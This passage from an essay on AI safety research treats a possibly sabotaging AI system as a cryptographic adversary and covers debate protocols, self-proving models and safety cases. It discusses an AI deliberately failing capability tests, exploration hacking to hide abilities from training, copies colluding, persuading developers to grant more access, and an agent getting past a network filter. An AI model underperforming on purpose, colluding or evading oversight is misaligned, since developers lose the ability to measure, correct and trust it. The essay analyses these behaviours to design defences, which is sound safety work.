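Buhl and colleagues consider a system that does AI research inside a company and might report false results. They count an answer as a failure if it is incorrect, and they exclude questions that call for value judgements. This is narrower than defining acceptable behaviour in general, but someone still has to recognise an incorrect answer to a task that would take a person 5 to 15 days. They therefore define correctness by a hypothetical process in which every argument and counterargument is written out and a human judge assesses each line of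 debate. The standard can be used in a proof, but no referee can apply it directly because the process is impractical to run. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that the standard also misses reports that mislead with true statements.

An adversary model must also state the adversary's abilities. A cryptographer can assume that the adversary has far more computing power than the honest parties, because a slightly longer key makes the adversary's task enormously harder. People who check an AI system's work have no such advantage. Buhl and colleagues assume that their system is only slightly more capable than people and therefore can't manipulate its training by predicting how each update will change it.

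Kerckhoffs's principle suggests assuming that the system knows how its developers test and monitor it, since they may have published their methods. The developers can still keep fresh random choices secret from it, such as which answers they will check next.

The system may also have tools and many copies. The safest adversary model treats all the copies as one adversary, even if they can't exchange messages, because identical copies with the same information may form the same plan. Buhl and colleagues require a separate argument that the copy doing research and the copy answering developers' questions won't coordinate. They also worry that a model trained to imitate human judges might collude with the system it judges.

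The interface has to include every channel between the system and the world. In Buhl and colleagues' design, the research copy works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, then sends out a report, and the developers reset the data centre. The report is a channel, and so are conversations in which the other copy might persuade a developer to give it more access. Training is also a channel, because the system's behaviour in training affects how its later versions behave. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that an agent in a training run had got past a network filter, so a model of the interface also has to allow for barriers that fail.

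### Assuming that the system can't do something

The remaining part is the hardness assumption. Its natural counterpart is a claim that the system can't do a certain task. To make the claim refutable, a developer could state it like this:

> No prompt or further training that uses less than a stated amount of computation makes this model complete task T in more than 1 percent of attempts.

The claim is falsifiable in the cryptographers' sense if a referee can recognise success, because anyone who gets the model to do the task more often than claimed refutes it. It fits less well with Goldwasser and Kalai's rule that an assumption should be independent of the construction. Nobody has a reason to study what a particular model can't do until that model exists, and each new model needs a new assumption.

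Failed attempts are also much weaker evidence when the AI system is the adversary. People who try to factor large numbers want to succeed and can become famous if they do. A system that works against its developers may have a reason to fail their tests on purpose. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a system can do a dangerous task, and that a capable system would pass a test of this ability 95 percent of the time. If the system always tries its best, one failed test lowers the developer's estimate from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If there is also a 50 percent chance that a capable system would hide the ability, one failed test lowers the estimate only to 34 percent, and no number of further failures can bring it below one in three.

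Even an accurate limit on what an AI system can do may soon be out of date. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, estimates a system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI had released in August 2025. (A later correction lowered some recent values by up to 20 percent.) In May 2026, METR estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that its tasks can't measure longer horizons reliably. This lower limit can't support a claim that the system is unable to do something, which requires an upper limit. If horizons double roughly every four months, as Anthropic estimated in June 2026, an eightfold safety margin would last about a year.

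### Verifiers that are safe against any prover

Some proofs need no assumption about what the system can do. In an *interactive proof*, a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a statement is true, and the verifier may ask random questions. Suppose Bob is colour-blind, and Alice claims that two otherwise identical balls differ in colour. Bob puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks Alice whether he swapped them. If the balls had the same colour, Alice could only guess, however clever she was and whatever she wanted, and she would answer twenty questions correctly about once in a million attempts.

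*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to AI. A *self-proving model* gives an answer and then proves it correct to a fixed verifier, a simple program that people have written and analysed. The verifier must reject every wrong answer with high probability, even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code.

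The test task was to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Suppose the model claims that the answer for 84 and 30 is 6. It must also supply two integers that combine 84 and 30 to make 6, such as −1 and 3, because −1·84 + 3·30 = 6. The verifier checks this sum and checks that 6 divides both numbers. Any common divisor of 84 and 30 must also divide the sum, so none can be larger than 6. A model that gave a wrong answer couldn't supply a valid proof. For example, an answer of 12 would fail because 12 doesn't divide 30, and an answer of 3 would fail because every combination of 84 and 30 is a multiple of 6.

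Amit and colleagues trained small language models on numbers up to 10,000 and tested them on 1,000 new pairs:

| Training | Correct answers | Answers with a valid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Examples of valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewards for convincing the verifier | 98.9% | 78–79% |
| Valid proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

The model in the last row fails to prove 4 percent of its answers. The verifier rejects those answers whether they are right or wrong, so the failures make the model less useful but no less safe. The 96 percent success rate is an average for numbers like those in training, while the protection against wrong answers holds for every pair of numbers and every prover.

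The method needs a task with a precise definition of correctness and a verifier designed for that task. Amit and colleagues' training methods also need a separate model for each task. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) point out this reliance on hand-made verifiers and study trained verifiers. A trained verifier could handle tasks with less precise definitions of correctness, but its developers would again have to ask whether some prover could fool it.

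### Debate

Many tasks have no such verifier. Whether a contract is acceptable, for example, depends on human judgement. A proof can treat that judgement as an oracle, which the verifier should consult as rarely as possible. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites a theorem that no interactive proof can handle every computation that uses an oracle. For instance, if a conclusion depends on every one of 1,000 human answers, the verifier has to check them all.

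In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei suggested adding a second prover. Two AI systems debate a question, repeatedly narrowing their disagreement until a human judge can settle it. For example, one system might write a large piece of software and the other claim that it contains a bug. After several exchanges, they might disagree only about which version of a library the company uses, which the judge can look up.

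A dishonest debater can hide one false step among many. Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime, although it is the product of two large primes. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. A fast test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, so at least one of the ten claims must be false. But Bob would have to factor the number to find a false one, and RSA's security depends on that being hard. Debate researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

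Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a protocol in which Bob doesn't have to find the false step. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, makes a claim. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that it is true.
2. Alice breaks the claim into a few subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for those.
3. Alice may say that Bob's earlier probability was too high or too low. She gains if his new probabilities bear her out and loses if they point the other way.
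4. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the previous two steps for it.
5. At the last level a person judges the subclaim. Alice gains or loses according to how far off Bob's probability was and whether she predicted the direction of his error.

Suppose Alice's argument has ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that the main claim is false and that each subclaim has a 90 percent chance of being true. These estimates are consistent because he expects exactly one subclaim to be false. If Alice picks a subclaim and says that 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, so on average she gains nothing.

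Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Alice can expect at least a certain small reward on nearly all questions, whatever Bob does. They also prove that if Alice gives wrong answers, some strategy for Bob can keep her average reward close to that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she gets right. A developer can therefore judge from Alice's average reward whether training has worked.

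The first half needs two assumptions. Alice must be able to answer every subclaim that her argument might lead to, and the argument must be *stable*, which means that small errors in the subclaims rarely change the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, for some fixed number ρ. For example, if two thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, a quarter of those favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. A proof with 100 essential steps is far less stable. If exactly one step is always wrong, and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step is wrong only 1 percent of the time but the proof always fails, so ρ is 100.

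When an argument is unstable, Bob can still defeat false claims, but he can also defeat true ones. The protocol may therefore reject a correct mathematical proof, which makes it less useful but not less safe.

The second half of the theorem shows that a suitable Bob exists, but not how to find him. The proof builds him step by step using the true answers, which nobody has, so training would have to find him without them. The proof resembles Bellare's HMAC proof, whose solver contains a pair of messages that nobody can find. The upper bound on the computation Bob needs also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten.

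A further reason for caution is that an earlier version of the paper defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and corrected the error, and they co-wrote the July 2026 version.

### One prover instead of two

Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can rely on two AI systems having equal abilities and one of them being truthful, so they returned to a single prover and restricted the task instead. Their main method requires a *robust* computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers change. The prover has to misreport more than that fraction to get a false result accepted, and random checks will probably catch it. If the fraction is 5 percent, 100 random checks miss the deception about 0.6 percent of the time. The protocol also requires further proofs that the prover asked the right questions.

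Robustness is a reasonable requirement when the result summarises many uncertain judgements, but one bad passage may be enough for sabotage. Chen and colleagues give the example of a long contract in which every passage must be correct. They suggest making tasks robust by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if three people judge each of 1,000 passages, changing two of the 3,000 answers can still turn a rejection into an acceptance. The computation is therefore robust only to very small changes, and the verifier would need well over a thousand checks.

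Some of their protocols are safe against provers of any power. Others are faster but assume that the prover can't break certain cryptographic tools. This assumption is also a claim about what an AI system can't do, but it is better supported than a claim based on a test the system failed, because many people have tried to break such tools and wanted to succeed. An AI system that is better at mathematics than they are could still break them.

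Cryptographic assumptions can also count against the developer, as they do in the proofs about the limits of filters that Vaikuntanathan surveys.

### From a theorem to a safety case

Buhl and colleagues show how a debate theorem could fit into a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular way. Theirs rests on four claims:

1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as it can.
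2. A system that plays the game well gives correct answers except in a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate low.
4. The remaining errors can't add up to an unacceptable outcome.

The theorem supports the second claim, but the claim also depends on the human judges. Their random mistakes should cancel out over many debates, but a shared bias would reward the same wrong answers every time. A debater could also define a word differently in different subclaims, and judges who see only the last step of a debate might not notice.

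The first claim raises the problem of deliberate failure again. To hide certain arguments from its developers, a system could avoid using them in training, so training would never reinforce them. Buhl and colleagues call this *exploration hacking*. They need evidence that the system isn't forgoing higher rewards, and they admit that nobody knows how to get it reliably. They still think this is easier than detecting hidden motives, because developers can measure reward.

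Buhl and colleagues conclude that their sketch doesn't yet allow a strong argument that any system is safe. *Clear, Compelling Arguments (2026)* objects more broadly to safety cases of this type, because AI researchers have mostly used them to justify a system after building it, while industries with dangerous equipment use them to find and reduce hazards throughout a product's life. Buhl and colleagues' plan does continue training and checking during use, but it starts from one feared outcome, sabotage by the system, and doesn't survey everything that could go wrong.

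### Proofs about the outside world

David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a more ambitious kind of proof in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their approach needs a mathematical model of how the system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. For a delivery drone, the world model might describe its motors and all winds up to 15 metres per second, and the specification might require it to stay 10 metres from any building. The proof would cover every wind in the model, but not a gust of 20 metres per second.

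Critics such as Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), reply that such proofs apply to symbols, not the physical world. They doubt that anyone can model people or living organisms accurately enough to rule out the most serious threats. Bluetooth pairing shows how damaging even a small mismatch between a model and the real system can be. An adversarial AI system makes this worse because it may look for the places where the model is wrong.

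Supporters can answer that the model doesn't have to be exact. It can cover a wide range of possibilities, including unlikely ones, and the guarantee can be a limit on the probability of harm. This answer is convincing for a drone or a power grid, because engineers already know which quantities matter. It is much less convincing for a system that talks to people, because the model would have to predict what the system could persuade them to do.

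Luke Muehlhauser had considered the limits of such guarantees in a 2013 essay, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He then directed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favoured a mathematical approach to AI safety. He warned that a proof may contain mistakes or rest on false assumptions, but still thought proofs worth having because they can give more confidence than testing alone.

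### Whether to treat the system as an adversary at all

Developers can apply the analogy with cryptography by planning for the worst case, as Goldreich recommends. Buhl and colleagues do this for the errors that remain after training. They can't tell which answers will be wrong or why, so they assume that a hostile and highly competent system chose every error for maximum effect. The developer then doesn't have to guess the system's motives. A less demanding model could be based on covert adversaries, who cheat only when they are unlikely to get caught, but the developer would have to assume that the system cares about getting caught.

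Others think that a developer who has to outwit the system has already made the main mistake. Unlike the designers of an encryption scheme, who can't choose its attackers, AI developers shape the system they are guarding against. On this view, they should aim for a system that doesn't search for flaws in its safeguards, and treat those safeguards as a second line of defence. A system that would do harm if it had unlimited power is badly designed even if it never finds an opportunity. It uses computing power to look for flaws that its developers don't want it to find, and if it becomes much more capable than they are, it may find a way around the safeguards that they never considered.

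This aim is sensible, but it doesn't remove the need for evidence. A system that isn't looking for flaws and one that is waiting for a better opportunity may behave identically in every test. Worst-case planning lets developers ignore this difference only where a few errors do little damage, because they can then find mistakes and retrain the system before the harm adds up. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that their argument doesn't hold where a single action could cause a catastrophe. There, developers need reason to believe that the system won't take that action the first time it can.
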